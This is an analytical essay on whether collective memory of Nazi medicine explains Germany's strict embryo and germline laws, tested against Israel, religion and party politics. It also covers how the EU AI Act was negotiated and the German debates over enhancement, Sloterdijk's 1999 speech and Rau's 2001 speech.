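# How national historical memory shapes the regulation of AI and other transformative technologies

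## What does it mean for a country's memory to shape its technology law?

Collective memory is the account of its past that a society keeps alive through its schools, memorials, courts, political parties and professions. Scholars and politicians often use it to explain why rich democracies with similar science regulate that science differently. Germany is the usual example. It restricts research on human embryos, and the genetic selection of embryos, more than most comparable countries do, and German judges, legislators and doctors often give the Nazi past, particularly Nazi eugenics, as the reason. Eugenics is the attempt to change a population's inherited traits by controlling who is born, and the Nazi state pursued it through forced sterilisation and the murder of disabled people. By the same reasoning, one might expect a country that lived under a secret police to want strict limits on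 artificial intelligence (AI) that watches and classifies people.

Israel is a problem for this explanation. The Holocaust is as central to public life there as it is in Germany, yet Israeli governments promote genetic testing of embryos, which German law restricts. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* (Raz, Halsband and colleagues, 2025) compares the two countries' rules. German doctors may test an embryo's genes only for severe hereditary disease and only with prior ethics approval. German law prohibits polygenic screening, which adds up many small genetic effects to estimate the risk of common conditions such as diabetes. Israel pays for embryo testing for disease, has no explicit legal framework for polygenic screening, and has one of the world's highest rates of fertility treatment per person. Remembering the same crime therefore does not by itself produce the same law, and an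 account of how memory shapes regulation needs to include other factors.

### In vitro fertilisation and spare embryos

Most of the laws in question concern in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which produced its first baby, Louise Brown, in 1978. Doctors fertilise eggs in a dish, let the embryos grow for a few days and place one or more in the womb. Many fertilised eggs fail to develop, so clinics commonly fertilise more than they expect to use, which can leave spare embryos. A clinic can freeze these, discard them or, where the law allows it, pass them to researchers, who may derive stem cells that can grow into many kinds of tissue. Having several embryos also lets a clinic choose among them. In preimplantation genetic diagnosis, the clinic tests embryos for a particular disease and transfers one without it.

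Much therefore depends on how many embryos a clinic may make. Under Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, a clinic may create only as many embryos as it will place in the woman who supplied the eggs, and never more than three, according to Sheila Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005). *Between "Medical" and "Social" Egg Freezing* notes that German clinics may still freeze fertilised eggs at the pronuclear stage, before the genetic material of egg and sperm has merged. Israeli clinics, by contrast, hold tens of thousands of spare frozen embryos, according to *I6 passages*, a study of a stem cell line that came from one of these embryos.

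### From an event to a statute

The idea of collective memory comes from the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945). *The Collective Memory Reader* (Olick, Vinitzky-Seroussi and Levy, 2011) describes him as the acknowledged founder of the field. Halbwachs argued that people reconstruct their own past from clues that others supply, and so remember as members of families, trades and towns. *The Invention of Cultural Memory* (Erll, 2025) points out that he used one name for two different things without saying so: a person's own recollection, which always has a social setting, and a version of the past that people make together through conversation, media and institutions. The shared version matters more for technology law, since almost nobody who votes on embryos or AI today was an adult in 1945. For example, a German pupil who visits the memorial at Hadamar, where doctors murdered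 disabled patients, takes part in a collective memory of events she never saw.

A *lesson* is the rule of conduct that people draw from a remembered event, and one event can yield several. One person might conclude from the Holocaust that no authority may ever rank human lives, while another might conclude that the Jewish people must secure its own survival.

Neither conclusion becomes law without a *carrier*, an institution or group that brings a lesson into lawmaking, such as a constitution, a court, a profession or a disability movement. Lebenshilfe, a German disability organisation, is one example. *Non-invasive prenatal testing in Germany* lists it among the critics who fear that a publicly funded blood test in pregnancy could lead to the disappearance of people born with disabilities, in a debate that the Nazi past strongly influences.

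Once a lesson from history becomes law, it may last for reasons unrelated to that history. *Path dependence* is the tendency of an early legal choice to limit later ones, even after the original reasons for it fade. If a law keeps a country's clinics from accumulating spare embryos, for instance, few of its researchers will come to depend on them, and few will lobby to change the law.

While national memory concerns the past, a *sociotechnical imaginary* is a shared, institutionally backed picture of the future that a country wants from science and technology. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the concept using nuclear power, which the American state treated as a danger to contain and the South Korean state as a means of national development. German stem cell policy involves both memory and an imaginary. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*,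 an earlier research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, describes that policy as a conflict between a vision of what Germany could be and a vision of what it has been.

### Memory, history and national culture

Halbwachs distinguished sharply between memory and history. In *The Collective Memory*, published after his death, he argued that historians can reconstruct any period, including one that no longer concerns anybody, whereas a group keeps only the part of its past that still matters to it. On this view, there is one history but as many memories as there are groups. He even thought "historical memory" an unfortunate phrase, because it joins two opposed terms. He was not wholly consistent, however. Erll finds a wider sense of memory elsewhere in his work, which would include a schoolbook chapter on the 1930s that his strict contrast would class as history.

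An event can be large in the historical record and absent from memory. Several democracies, including the United States and Sweden, sterilised people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, but those laws can hardly influence a legislator who has never heard of them. "Germany remembers" is also shorthand for what particular groups of Germans remember. Halbwachs thought the nation was too remote from most people's lives to hold much of their memory, and focused on smaller groups, such as lawyers who remember their cases and doctors who remember their patients. Judges, geneticists, bishops and disability campaigners may each remember the same years differently, and the law may reflect the memory of whichever group had access to the people drafting it.

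Memory also differs from national culture. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on general traits such as individualism and "uncertainty avoidance", roughly how much people dislike unpredictable situations. According to *Cross-cultural perspectives on intelligent assistive technology in dementia care*, his scores imply that Germans should be readier than Israelis to accept new technology. Yet German law on embryos is more restrictive than Israeli law. The scores are coarse, and this contrast doesn't refute every cultural explanation, but a general attitude to novelty cannot account for it.

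Jasanoff offers a much better cultural account, which seriously rivals memory as an explanation. She defines political culture as the established ways a community makes binding choices. Comparing Britain, Germany and the United States on abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops, she found that Germans tended to write tight statutory rules, while the British relied on expert bodies and the Americans on markets and courts. In 2004 the German parliament set up a national register of genetically modified crops and made growers pay for contaminating their neighbours' fields. Explaining that law does not require the memory of eugenics. If the same legal habit also produced Germany's embryo rules, the Nazi past may have had less to do with them than Germans suppose. Yet Jasanoff connects the German dislike of ungoverned spaces with the legal order built after the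 war, so memory could be one source of the habit.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim that memory shapes technology law can mean quite different things. In its strongest form, it means that someone who knows what a country remembers can predict what it will want from a new technology. Such predictions would be very useful for AI, where many rules do not exist yet. If memory means remembered events, Germany and Israel contradict the claim, because both remember the Holocaust but want different things from technology. A defender could plausibly reply that the two societies drew different lessons from it. But if the only evidence for the German lesson is German law, the lesson cannot explain that law. The analyst needs separate evidence from schoolbooks, judgments or party programmes, preferably from before the law existed.

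The more modest carrier claim is that memory, however vivid it may be to the public, matters little unless some institution or group has turned its lesson into law. On this view, law and public opinion can diverge, and in Germany they have. *Secular Citizens, Pious MPs* (Arzheimer, 2020) used a large survey experiment and found that the population held more permissive views on preimplantation genetic diagnosis than its legislators did. Reflecting on arguments from the parliamentary debate did not change this, and many respondents rejected the case against testing. The result fits the carrier claim, but religiosity is a simpler possible explanation that doesn't involve memory. It strongly affected the views of both citizens and legislators, and it was much higher in parliament.

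Sceptics prefer a rhetoric claim: politicians take their positions on other grounds, such as faith, party or commercial interest, and invoke memory only to argue for them. *Strange bedfellows*, an analysis of the German parliament's 2011 free vote on embryo testing, lends this some support. Christian groups and the New Left, the protest milieu from which the Green party grew, both connect modern embryology with Nazi eugenics, but Catholic identity, membership in Christian organisations and party predicted which members of parliament resisted testing. The Greens are harder for sceptics to explain, because they still tended to hold restrictive views after the analysis had allowed for religious and professional ties, and faith cannot account for that. They may have had other reasons, or the party may itself have carried the memory of Nazi eugenics, and we cannot tell which from the votes alone.

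The role of historical memory may differ from one technology to another, even within the same country. A lesson from the past could be written into a country's embryo law but be only rhetoric in its debate on AI.

### Four tests

Four tests help to tell these claims apart: citation, timing, comparison and cost.

Citation is the easiest test to apply, because parliamentary debates, judgments and the memoranda that accompany bills usually show whether the people who made the decision invoked the event. A citation shows that the memory was available and that the speaker expected it to persuade others, but not whether it had persuaded the speaker. In *Analogies at War*, Khong examined this problem in the American decisions of 1965 to intervene in Vietnam, when leaders had the Korean War and the Munich Agreement with Hitler in mind. Drawing on interviews with senior officials, he argued that they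 used such analogies to work out what situation they faced as well as to justify what they did. If he is right, we cannot assume by default that such references are only rhetoric. His approach also suggests that private records deserve more weight than speeches, since ministers have less reason to embellish an argument that voters will not hear. The absence of a citation is ambiguous too, because a judge who applies a constitutional guarantee of human dignity need not mention 1933 if the drafters of the guarantee had it in mind.

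For the timing test, the relevant date is when a society publicly remembered the event, which may be decades after it happened. A rule that is older than the memory cannot have come from it. For example, the German statute that makes abortion a crime dates from the nineteenth century, as Jasanoff notes, so the memory of Nazism cannot be its origin, though it may have helped keep the statute in force. A rule that is newer than the memory may still have come from something else. Germany passed the Embryo Protection Act 45 years after the war and 12 years after the first IVF birth. In that time it acquired politically strong churches, a women's movement, a disability movement and a Green party, any of which might have produced a strict law.

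The comparison test is to check whether countries with the same memory act alike and countries without it act differently. It is the only one of the four tests that directly addresses the prediction claim, and the hardest to run well. Germany and Israel differ in religion, family policy, the strength of their disability movements and much else, and with only two cases, each of these differences could explain the outcome equally well. Adding countries helps only to a limited extent. Suppose that five yes-or-no factors could matter for AI law: a remembered dictatorship, strong churches, a large domestic industry, a conservative government and a recent terrorist attack. They can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, but the European Union (EU) has only 27 members, so many combinations will occur once or never, and nobody can hold four factors steady and watch the fifth vary. Governments also copy and bargain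 with one another, so the countries are not independent cases. Comparing technologies, regions or generations within one country is safer because more stays constant. The political scientist Barbara Prainsack, whom *I6 passages* quotes on Israeli embryo policy, warned that "Religion alone tends to explain too much, and therefore it explains too little," and the same is true of memory.

The most direct evidence that a rule is more than rhetoric is that a government keeps it despite losing research, investment or security as a result. Germany's record on stem cells is mixed. In 2002 its parliament voted to let researchers import stem cells that foreign laboratories had made before a set date. This kept to the principle that no embryo should die for German research, but still gave German scientists cells to work with. Because Germany relied on embryos destroyed abroad, it gave up less to keep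 its rule, and the case is only weak evidence. Even when a rule survives heavy losses, memory may not be the reason, since religious conviction and legislative inertia can also keep a rule in place. Jasanoff and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty. Political scientists who look for causes tend to take "national interest" as given, whereas these researchers ask how people come to imagine it. If memory affects what officials count as an interest, they may not see themselves as giving up anything that an analyst would call a sacrifice.

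### How the EU made its AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides the most useful evidence for these tests on AI, because 27 governments had to respond to the same draft over the same period. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for uses it classes as high-risk, with separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, in which the member governments sit, then had to agree on it. National officials worked through the draft article by article, and Coreper, the committee of the governments' ambassadors, prepared the Council's decisions. The Council reached its negotiating position, called a general approach, in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators for the Council, the Parliament and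 the Commission then held private talks, called a trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. The Parliament and the Council formally approved the text in the spring of 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

The finished law binds every member state, so a comparison between them has to look at what each government asked for during the negotiations. A government's final vote is poor evidence of that, because the Council can adopt a law with 15 of the 27 states if they represent 65 per cent of the EU's population, and a government that dislikes one article will often accept it for the sake of the rest. Written comments on early drafts and the statements that governments attach to their votes are better evidence.

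## How did the Nazi past enter Germany's law on embryos?

The memory of Nazi medicine influenced Germany's embryo law through the writers of the constitution, then through judges, and later through an expert commission and several protest movements. These groups did not all draw the same lesson from it.

### Nazi medicine and the Basic Law

Under the 1933 Act for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring, German courts ordered the sterilisation of people whose illnesses or disabilities officials considered hereditary. From 1939 doctors killed psychiatric patients and disabled people in a programme that the regime called "euthanasia", and doctors in the concentration camps experimented on prisoners. *The Dilemmas of German Bioethics* (Brown, 2004) quotes Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who in 1934 described National Socialism as "nothing but applied biology", and reports that nearly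 half of doctors rallied to the regime.

The first two articles of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, responded to these crimes. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all public authority to protect it. Article 2 gives every person a right to life and physical integrity, which the Weimar constitution had not expressly done. Neither article mentions the unborn. The *Judgment of 25 February 1975*, the first abortion ruling by Germany's constitutional court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht), reconstructs what the drafters said about them in January 1949. Theodor Heuss, a liberal who soon became federal president, told a committee that it should discuss forced sterilisation and, in connection with the right to life, abortion. Seebohm, of the small German Party, wanted a sentence that expressly protected "germinating life". A Christian Democrat replied that the right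 to life already covered it, but Greve, a Social Democrat, put on record that he and most of his friends did not read it that way. The committee rejected Seebohm's sentence by 11 votes to 7, and its written report explained that most members had thought it unnecessary. The drafters clearly had Nazi crimes in mind, but they did not agree on whether the right to life extended to life before birth.

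Most Germans at the time preferred not to discuss those crimes. In 1950, Hannah Arendt found a stubborn refusal "to face and come to terms with what really happened". According to Brown, doctors who had taken part in the killing and sterilisation went back to their practices and university posts, and nobody questioned them. In some German states, the clause of the Nazi sterilisation statute that set the conditions for a medically necessary abortion also remained in force after 1945. Only in the 1960s did younger Germans begin to ask what their parents had done. The constitution therefore contained a response to Nazi medicine well before the public had much collective memory of it, and the judges who later interpreted that response belonged to a society that had begun to discuss the crimes.

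### Two lessons in one judgment

In 1974 Social Democrats and liberals in the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, passed a law to stop punishing abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy if a doctor performed it and the woman had received counselling. The parliamentary opposition and five state governments challenged the law in the constitutional court, which struck down the twelve-week rule in February 1975 by six votes to two.

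The majority began by explaining the right to life in Article 2 mainly as a reaction to the Nazi state's killing of people it deemed "unworthy of life". The judges reasoned that a right with that origin must cover every living human individual. Citing biology, they held that an individual exists at the latest from the fourteenth day after conception, around the time the embryo implants in the womb. They saw no sharp break in later development at which protection could begin instead. They concluded that the state had to protect the unborn even against the mother, and to use criminal law if nothing else protected them well enough.

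Defenders of the 1974 law had pointed out that other Western democracies were liberalising abortion. At the end of the judgment, the majority replied that the Basic Law rests on principles that "can only be explained by historical experience" and by the confrontation with National Socialism. The majority held that countries without that experience could decide otherwise, but that the German parliament could not, even if public opinion changed generally.

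The two dissenting judges, Wiltraut Rupp-von Brünneck and Helmut Simon, accepted that Article 2 was a response to Nazi crimes, which they listed as mass killing in the camps and among the mentally ill, forced sterilisation and forced abortion, and experiments on people against their will. But they argued that the state had committed all of these, whereas the 1974 law concerned a woman who decided to end her own pregnancy. Moreover, the Nazi state had enforced the abortion ban more strictly than the Weimar Republic. In 1943 it raised the penalties, up to death for people whose repeated abortions on others were deemed to weaken the German people. The dissenters concluded that a decisive rejection of that state "requires restraint in dealing with criminal punishment".

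Both sides had their facts right. The Nazi regime forced some women to have abortions and forbade others to have them, because it treated childbearing as a tool of population policy. A judge who thinks the regime's central wrong was contempt for individual life will want the criminal law to protect the unborn, while one who thinks it was the state's power over people's bodies will want the criminal law kept out. The history alone doesn't determine which lesson to draw, so something else must have led these eight judges to their conclusions.

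The judges' party ties are the obvious alternative explanation for the ruling. Lange (2011), in *American Liberalism and Germany's Rejection of the National Socialist Past*, found that the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies had nominated five of the six majority judges, while the Social Democrats had backed both dissenters. Religion fits less well. Only three of the six were Catholic, and the majority let parliament exempt abortions after rape, for severe fetal damage or in serious social hardship, exemptions the Catholic Church opposed. Lange still gives the Nazi past a large role in the outcome, though he cites the constitutional scholar Donald Kommers, who thought it did not play a very large part in the court's reasoning. Lange has the better case, since the majority relied on history both to extend Article 2 to the unborn and to explain why Germany could not follow other democracies.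 But judges nominated by different parties could have cited the same crimes and upheld the law. Austria had also belonged to the Nazi state, and its constitutional court had already upheld a similar rule.

The majority also applied its lesson selectively in the exemption for fetal damage, which lawyers at the time called the "eugenic indication". The court had just condemned the idea of "life unworthy of life", yet it allowed parliament to leave abortion unpunished when doctors expected a severely disabled child. Brown notes that Germans have disputed the exemption ever since for that reason. The judges justified it by what the law could reasonably demand of the woman, and did not suggest that a disabled child's life was worth less.

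The court dealt only with pregnancy and did not decide the status of embryos in a laboratory, as Robertson (2004) points out in *Reproductive Technology in Germany and the United States*. The first IVF birth was still three years away. Rupp-von Brünneck objected that if development has no sharp breaks, the majority's reasoning would require protection from conception, not from day fourteen. But parliament later started protection within about a day of fertilisation.

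### From the Benda Commission to a criminal statute

IVF spread quickly in West Germany, from five medical teams in 1982 to 36 in 1986, by which time 624 children had been born there after IVF, according to the cabinet's report to the Bundestag on artificial fertilisation, *Kabinettbericht zur künstlichen Befruchtung beim Menschen* (1988). In May 1984 the ministers of justice and research had appointed a working group to examine IVF, genetic testing and gene therapy. It became known as the Benda Commission after its chairman, Ernst Benda, who had been president of the constitutional court in 1975 and had signed the majority judgment on abortion. His role in both is the most direct link in the chain from the Nazi past to the embryo law. The commission included representatives of scientific and medical societies, both large churches, employers and trade unions, as well as lawyers and a philosopher.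 The cabinet's list of members includes no disability or women's organisations.

The commission reported in November 1985. Five months later the Justice Ministry (Bundesjustizministerium) published its *Diskussionsentwurf eines Gesetzes zum Schutz von Embryonen* (1986), a discussion draft of an embryo protection law. The draft already banned creating embryos for research and altering the human germline. The ministry said it had deliberately limited criminal law to cases where especially important interests could not be protected without it. The first offence in the draft was injuring an embryo or fetus in a way that damaged the health of the person later born, a conventional concern about bodily harm. The final Act does not include this offence.

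Brown reports that the German Medical Association initially advised that researchers should regulate themselves, and that Chancellor Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrat-led government at first endorsed limited embryo research. The association issued guidelines, hoping to prevent a criminal statute, but critics widely thought them too permissive. Robertson traces the legislation to publicity in the late 1980s about doctors who had created embryos for research. That publicity may have hardened opinion, but it came too late to have started the process, because the ministry had its draft by April 1986.

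By February 1988 the government had ruled out any exception for research. In its report, the cabinet took human life to begin when the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. It argued that creating an embryo without intending to place it in a woman was hard to reconcile with the right to life in Article 2. It also rejected research on spare embryos, even those that would die anyway, because human life must not become an object for other people's purposes. Ministers considered the suggestion that such research might one day help against cancer or AIDS, but answered that no concrete medical question yet made it indispensable.

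Surprisingly, the cabinet report's case for the bans never mentions the Nazi period. The closest it comes is a warning that someone might use gene transfer to breed human beings. There is a good legal reason for this omission. The Basic Law guarantees freedom of research without any express reservation, so parliament could restrict research only by appealing to another constitutional value. To survive in court, the bans needed a basis in Article 1 or Article 2 much more than a reference to Auschwitz. Those articles already reflected the memory of Nazi rule, as the Constitutional Court had said in 1975. But a lawyer with no interest in history could have written the cabinet's whole argument, so the report cannot show whether that memory still influenced the people who used the argument.

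### What the Act forbids

Parliament held the final readings of the law on 24 October 1990 (Bundestag, *230. Sitzung*, 1990). The law is dated 13 December 1990 (Gesetze im Internet, *Gesetz zum Schutz von Embryonen*, 1990) and took effect on 1 January 1991. The table follows an English translation, the *Act for the Protection of Embryos*, and leaves out the rules on embryo testing that parliament added in 2011. A court may impose a fine instead of prison for any offence listed.

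| Section | What it punishes | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fertilising an egg for any purpose except a pregnancy of the woman it came from; giving a woman another woman's egg; transferring more than three embryos in one treatment cycle; fertilising more eggs than the clinic will transfer in that cycle; assisting surrogacy | 3 years |
| 2 | Selling, acquiring or using an embryo for a purpose other than its own preservation; growing one outside the body except to bring about a pregnancy | 3 years |
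| 3 | Choosing sperm to determine a child's sex, except to avoid a severe sex-linked disease | 1 year |
| 4 | Fertilising an egg or transferring an embryo without consent; knowingly using the sperm of a dead man | 3 years |
| 5 | Altering the human germline | 5 years |
| 6 | Cloning | 5 years |
| 7 | Making chimeras, which combine cells from different embryos, or human-animal hybrids | 5 years |

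Section 1 of the Act ties each fertilisation to a planned pregnancy, which should prevent spare embryos. Section 2 bars research on any that still arise, for example when the patient falls ill before the transfer. Under the Act, an embryo is a fertilised egg whose nuclei have fused, or any cell taken from an embryo that could still develop into a complete individual. Splitting off such a cell for study therefore counts as cloning. The Act punishes doctors and other helpers for egg donation and surrogacy, but not the women involved or the intended parents. Robertson writes that the Act also banned freezing embryos, but section 9 lets physicians preserve them. The limit on fertilisation does, however, leave few to freeze.

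Only a few of these offences correspond to something the Nazi state did. Section 4 comes closest, because sterilisation and camp experiments were procedures on people who had not consented. The research ban in section 2 also recalls the experiments, but an embryo, unlike the prisoners, cannot suffer or refuse. People who find the comparison compelling have usually already decided that an embryo is a human subject, which the Nazi past cannot establish. The germline ban relates to Nazi ambitions to breed a better population.

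Section 3 fits the history badly. It forbids choosing a child's sex, which was not a Nazi programme, but makes an exception for parents who want to avoid a hereditary disease, and gives Duchenne muscular dystrophy as an example. Preventing the birth of people with hereditary diseases was the declared aim of the 1933 sterilisation law. The obvious defence is that these parents choose for themselves, while the Nazi state used force. This is a good defence, but it relies on the lesson the dissenters drew in 1975, that the wrong lay in state coercion. If that is the lesson, much of the rest of the Act is harder to justify.

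The other provisions have different origins. The limit of three embryos reflects the medicine of the time. According to the cabinet report, transferring one embryo gave a chance of pregnancy of just under 10 per cent, and transferring three or four raised it to 25 or 28 per cent at the best centres. Robertson thinks the limit was meant to reduce dangerous multiple pregnancies, and liberal countries such as Britain and Belgium have similar ones. The government justified the ban on surrogacy by citing the exploitation of women and the harm to a child when one woman bears it and another raises it. The matter had become urgent when an American-style surrogacy agency opened in Frankfurt in October 1987. The bans on human cloning and human-animal hybrids could not have been responses to Nazi practice, because neither was possible in the 1940s. The newspaper *Die Welt* argued that Hitler would have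 welcomed cloning, but only in 1997, seven years after parliament had banned it. The Act also reserves IVF and embryo transfer for physicians, which suggests that distrust of a profession that had willingly served the Nazi state was not its only inspiration.

### The coalition behind the Act

Brown writes that conservatives who opposed abortion joined with Social Democrats and Greens who supported abortion rights to pass the Act. The conservatives held that the embryo was a human life and that nobody might destroy it. The Social Democrats and Greens could hardly say the same, since they had defended a woman's right to end a pregnancy. But they could oppose embryo research without giving up that position, because the woman's claim rests on the embryo being inside her body, and a researcher has no such claim. According to Brown, much of the German public was willing to give pregnant women some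 freedom to decide, but none to scientists who wanted to use embryos.

Parliamentary papers show a looser alliance than Brown's phrase suggests. Däubler-Gmelin, Schmidt and colleagues (1989) introduced a rival bill for the Social Democrats, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Regelung von Problemen der künstlichen Befruchtung beim Menschen*, arguing that such varied problems needed more differentiated rules. On the day of the final readings, the party also sought a stricter law than the government did on one point. Its amendment, the Bundestag's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD* (1990), proposed punishing doctors who inseminated a woman with sperm from a man who was neither her husband nor her long-term partner.

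The Greens had their own draft, which the feminist law journal *Streit* printed beside the Bundesjustizministerium's *Diskussionsentwurf* of 1988. According to *Streit*, the Greens' draft would have let couples continue fertility treatment with their own eggs and sperm but restricted research more tightly. Schmidt (1990), in *Entschließungsantrag der Abgeordneten Frau Schmidt (Hamburg) und der Fraktion DIE GRÜNEN/Bündnis 90*, argued for the party's position in terms of women's freedom, complaining that authorities around the world already regulated and manipulated women's decisions about having children and that IVF was a further step. Waldschmidt (1990), in *Das Embryonenschutzgesetz wird verschlimmbessert*, reported heavy criticism from experts at a hearing on the government's bill in March 1990. The governing parties then proposed amendments that, according to the title, improved the bill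 for the worse. The camps all objected to embryo research but disagreed about nearly everything around it.

Outside parliament, people often invoked the Nazi past. When the government backed a European genome project in 1988, the Greens warned that the history of 1933 to 1945 ought to make Germans especially sensitive to genetic technology. Women's groups described genetic counselling as a continuation of Nazi eugenics. In 1989 the philosopher Peter Singer, who with Helga Kuhse had defended killing some severely disabled infants, came to lecture in Germany. Protesters shouted him down, and one attacked him. Oliver Tolmein, whom Brown describes as a leader of the disabled activists' "Cripples Movement", compared debating with Singer to debating whether the Aryan race was superior.

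The movements cited the Nazi past where the cabinet report did not, but the timing limits how much influence they can have had on the law. The ministry had drafted its main bans in April 1986, before the genome dispute and the Singer affair, so neither can have caused them, though both may have made it harder for the government to weaken them. Disability activists also got little of what they wanted, since the Act did not change the rules on prenatal testing or on abortion after a diagnosis. The left also had a motive that had little to do with the Nazi past. The same circles campaigned against nuclear power, and Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a bestseller in the 1980s, gave Germans of all parties a general argument for limiting powerful technologies.

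### Would Christian doctrine have produced the same law?

A sceptic could argue that religion explains Germany's embryo law without the Nazi past. Christian teaching that life is sacred from its beginning is much older than 1933. In the 1980s Christian Democrats led the government, and both large churches were represented on the Benda Commission. Comparisons with other countries also seem to support the religious explanation. Robertson places Germany among the most restrictive countries in western Europe, together with Austria, Ireland and Italy, all of them traditionally Catholic. Italy's 2004 law was even stricter than Germany's, because it protected the embryo from the moment of insemination. Ireland was neutral in the war and had no history of Nazi doctors. The timing test cannot favour memory over religion here, because both the doctrine and the memory predate the law.

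The Act restricts fertility treatment much less than a law that followed church teaching would have. The two churches rejected donor insemination without reservation, according to the cabinet report, and church critics warned that IVF itself broke the unity of marriage, conception and birth. The Act permits both, and does not even require a couple to be married. It comes closest to the churches' position on research, but its wording there does not show whether church teaching or the memory of Nazism shaped it. The principle that human life must never serve merely as a means to other people's ends could come from the belief that God made man in his image, from Kant's philosophy or from the memory of the camps. Brown finds the first two in the postwar idea of dignity and describes both as responses to Nazism, so even the Christian argument that reached parliament in the 1980s may have been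 persuasive partly because of the Nazi past.

The government's change of mind also counts against the view that Christian doctrine alone explains the law. If doctrine had been enough, a cabinet led by Christian Democrats should have opposed embryo research from the start, but it first accepted some. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cabinet's liberal coalition partner or its research ministry may explain the early leniency, and the churches may have brought about the change. But doctrine does little to explain why Greens and feminists who rejected the church's position on abortion wanted research limits at least as tight as those the bishops wanted. Christian Democrats would probably have passed a strict embryo law without any memory of Nazi medicine, but they would have been much less likely to have the left's support, and they would have lacked a constitutional judgment that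 cited the Nazi past as a reason for Germany to differ from its neighbours.

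## What did history contribute to the German case against human enhancement?

Enhancement uses medicine to improve healthy people, or to give their descendants traits they would otherwise lack, whereas treatment aims to cure or prevent disease. Repairing the gene that causes cystic fibrosis would be treatment, and altering genes to give a child a better memory would be enhancement. Some changes would be both, such as strengthening the immune system, which would improve a healthy person and also prevent illness. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas mentions this example in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), a leading German argument against genetic enhancement.

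The objections behind the Embryo Protection Act do not apply easily to enhancement. Research destroys the embryo, while parents who choose enhancement intend the embryo to grow up and benefit from it. One might therefore expect history to matter more here, since the Nazis wanted to breed a better population.

### The ban on germline editing

Section 5 of the Act forbids anyone to alter the genes of a human germ cell, meaning an egg, a sperm or a cell that gives rise to them, or to use an altered one for fertilisation. DRZE's *Germline therapy and Embryo Protection Act*, a legal summary from a bioethics centre in Bonn, sets out the exceptions. Researchers may alter a germ cell outside the body if nobody uses it for fertilisation. Doctors commit no offence if a vaccine, radiation or chemotherapy unintentionally changes a patient's germ cells. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers eggs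 and sperm grown from reprogrammed cells, or abnormal embryos with three pronuclei instead of two.

The offence covers any change that a descendant could inherit, whatever its purpose. A doctor would break the law by making such a change to prevent a fatal disease, just as by making one to add height. A legislator worried only about breeding better people could have banned enhancement and allowed treatment.

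Safety explains the wider ban more easily. Nobody could perfect germline editing without trying it on embryos that become people, who would suffer from any mistake and might pass it on to their children. That risk exists whether the aim is treatment or enhancement, and objecting to it doesn't depend on the Nazi past. But the argument weakens as the technique improves, and anyone who wants to keep the ban after editing becomes safe needs another reason. In 2017, members of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, wrote a discussion paper that supported germline therapy if its risk was acceptably low compared with the disease. In *Germline Editing* (Biopolitical Times, 2024), the biologist Isabelle Bartram complains that they treated safety as the only question.

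### Sloterdijk and the language of breeding

In 1999 the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk gave a speech called "Rules for the Human Zoo". In Brown's summary, Sloterdijk argued that literature, philosophy and religion had tamed human beings by teaching them to respect one another, but that mass media and consumerism were undoing this. Society, or "its larger cultural faction", would have to find other ways to tame people. He asked whether genetic technology might one day let people plan human traits, and whether the species might move towards "optimal births and universal prenatal selection", but he did not propose a law.

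The speech caused a national scandal that lasted for months. In the weekly *Die Zeit*, Thomas Assheuer accused Sloterdijk of imagining a group of philosophers and geneticists who would revise the species without democratic debate. Much of the anger concerned two words, *Selektion* (selection) and *Züchtung* (breeding), which Germans had almost stopped using because of their association with Nazi eugenics. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat said that "selection" made him think instinctively of the ramp at Auschwitz, where SS doctors decided which new arrivals to kill at once.

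Sloterdijk answered with an open letter to Habermas, also in *Die Zeit*. He accused liberals of using the Nazi past to impose a "dictatorship of virtue", and declared that the era of the "overly normal sons of National Socialist fathers" was ending. According to Brown, some of his defenders cared more about this attack on German remembrance than about genetics. *Sobre as regras para o parque humano*, a Brazilian study of the speech, likewise attributes the dispute less to fear of genetics than to a loosening of the strict rules for interpreting postwar German history. That explains why the argument was so heated, but it was also about genetics. *Rethinking Humanism and Education Through Sloterdijk's Rules for the Human Zoo* (2024) finds that his proposed new humanism fits with later writing in favour of enhancement.

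Tugendhat's reaction was a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with choosing a child's genes. Assheuer's objection was stronger because Sloterdijk had speculated about planning the traits of a whole species without making clear who would do it. Brown, who largely approves of Germany's strict rules, thinks the Nazi taboo delayed open debate and may have made it harder to develop good liberal arguments for those rules.

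### Rau's Berlin speech

In *Wird alles gut?*, Johannes Rau (2001) called for progress on a human scale. He gave the address as federal president at the State Library in Berlin on 18 May. The German presidency is largely ceremonial, but the occasion mattered because Germany was debating stem cell imports and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat like Rau, wanted a strong biotechnology industry.

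Rau reminded his audience that "eugenics", "euthanasia" and "selection" had terrible connotations in Germany. In the same debate, Brown reports, he also used the past as evidence about science, saying that researchers under the Nazis had pursued their aims without moral scruples. This is a proper argument from history for outside control of scientists, but it does not settle what parents may choose. Rau also warned that people who begin to separate lives worth living from lives not worth living will be unable to stop.

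Rau also made arguments that did not depend on German history. Oliver Tolmein, the disability activist who had refused to debate with Singer, reports two of them in his commentary *Die Struktur der Dinge* (2001). Rau said that human rights violations do not become acceptable because they are profitable, and that Germany need not allow experiments merely because other countries do. He noted that other countries also have the death penalty, which nobody wanted to introduce in Germany.

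Schröder refused to comment on the speech. Tolmein expected it to have little effect, because presidents' speeches usually reflect a debate rather than change it. He also noticed that Rau had given researchers some leeway by saying there was plenty of room "this side of the Rubicon". In a poll that year, 70 per cent of Germans agreed with Rau that ethical concerns should always come first. Parliament still voted the following year to allow stem cell imports within limits.

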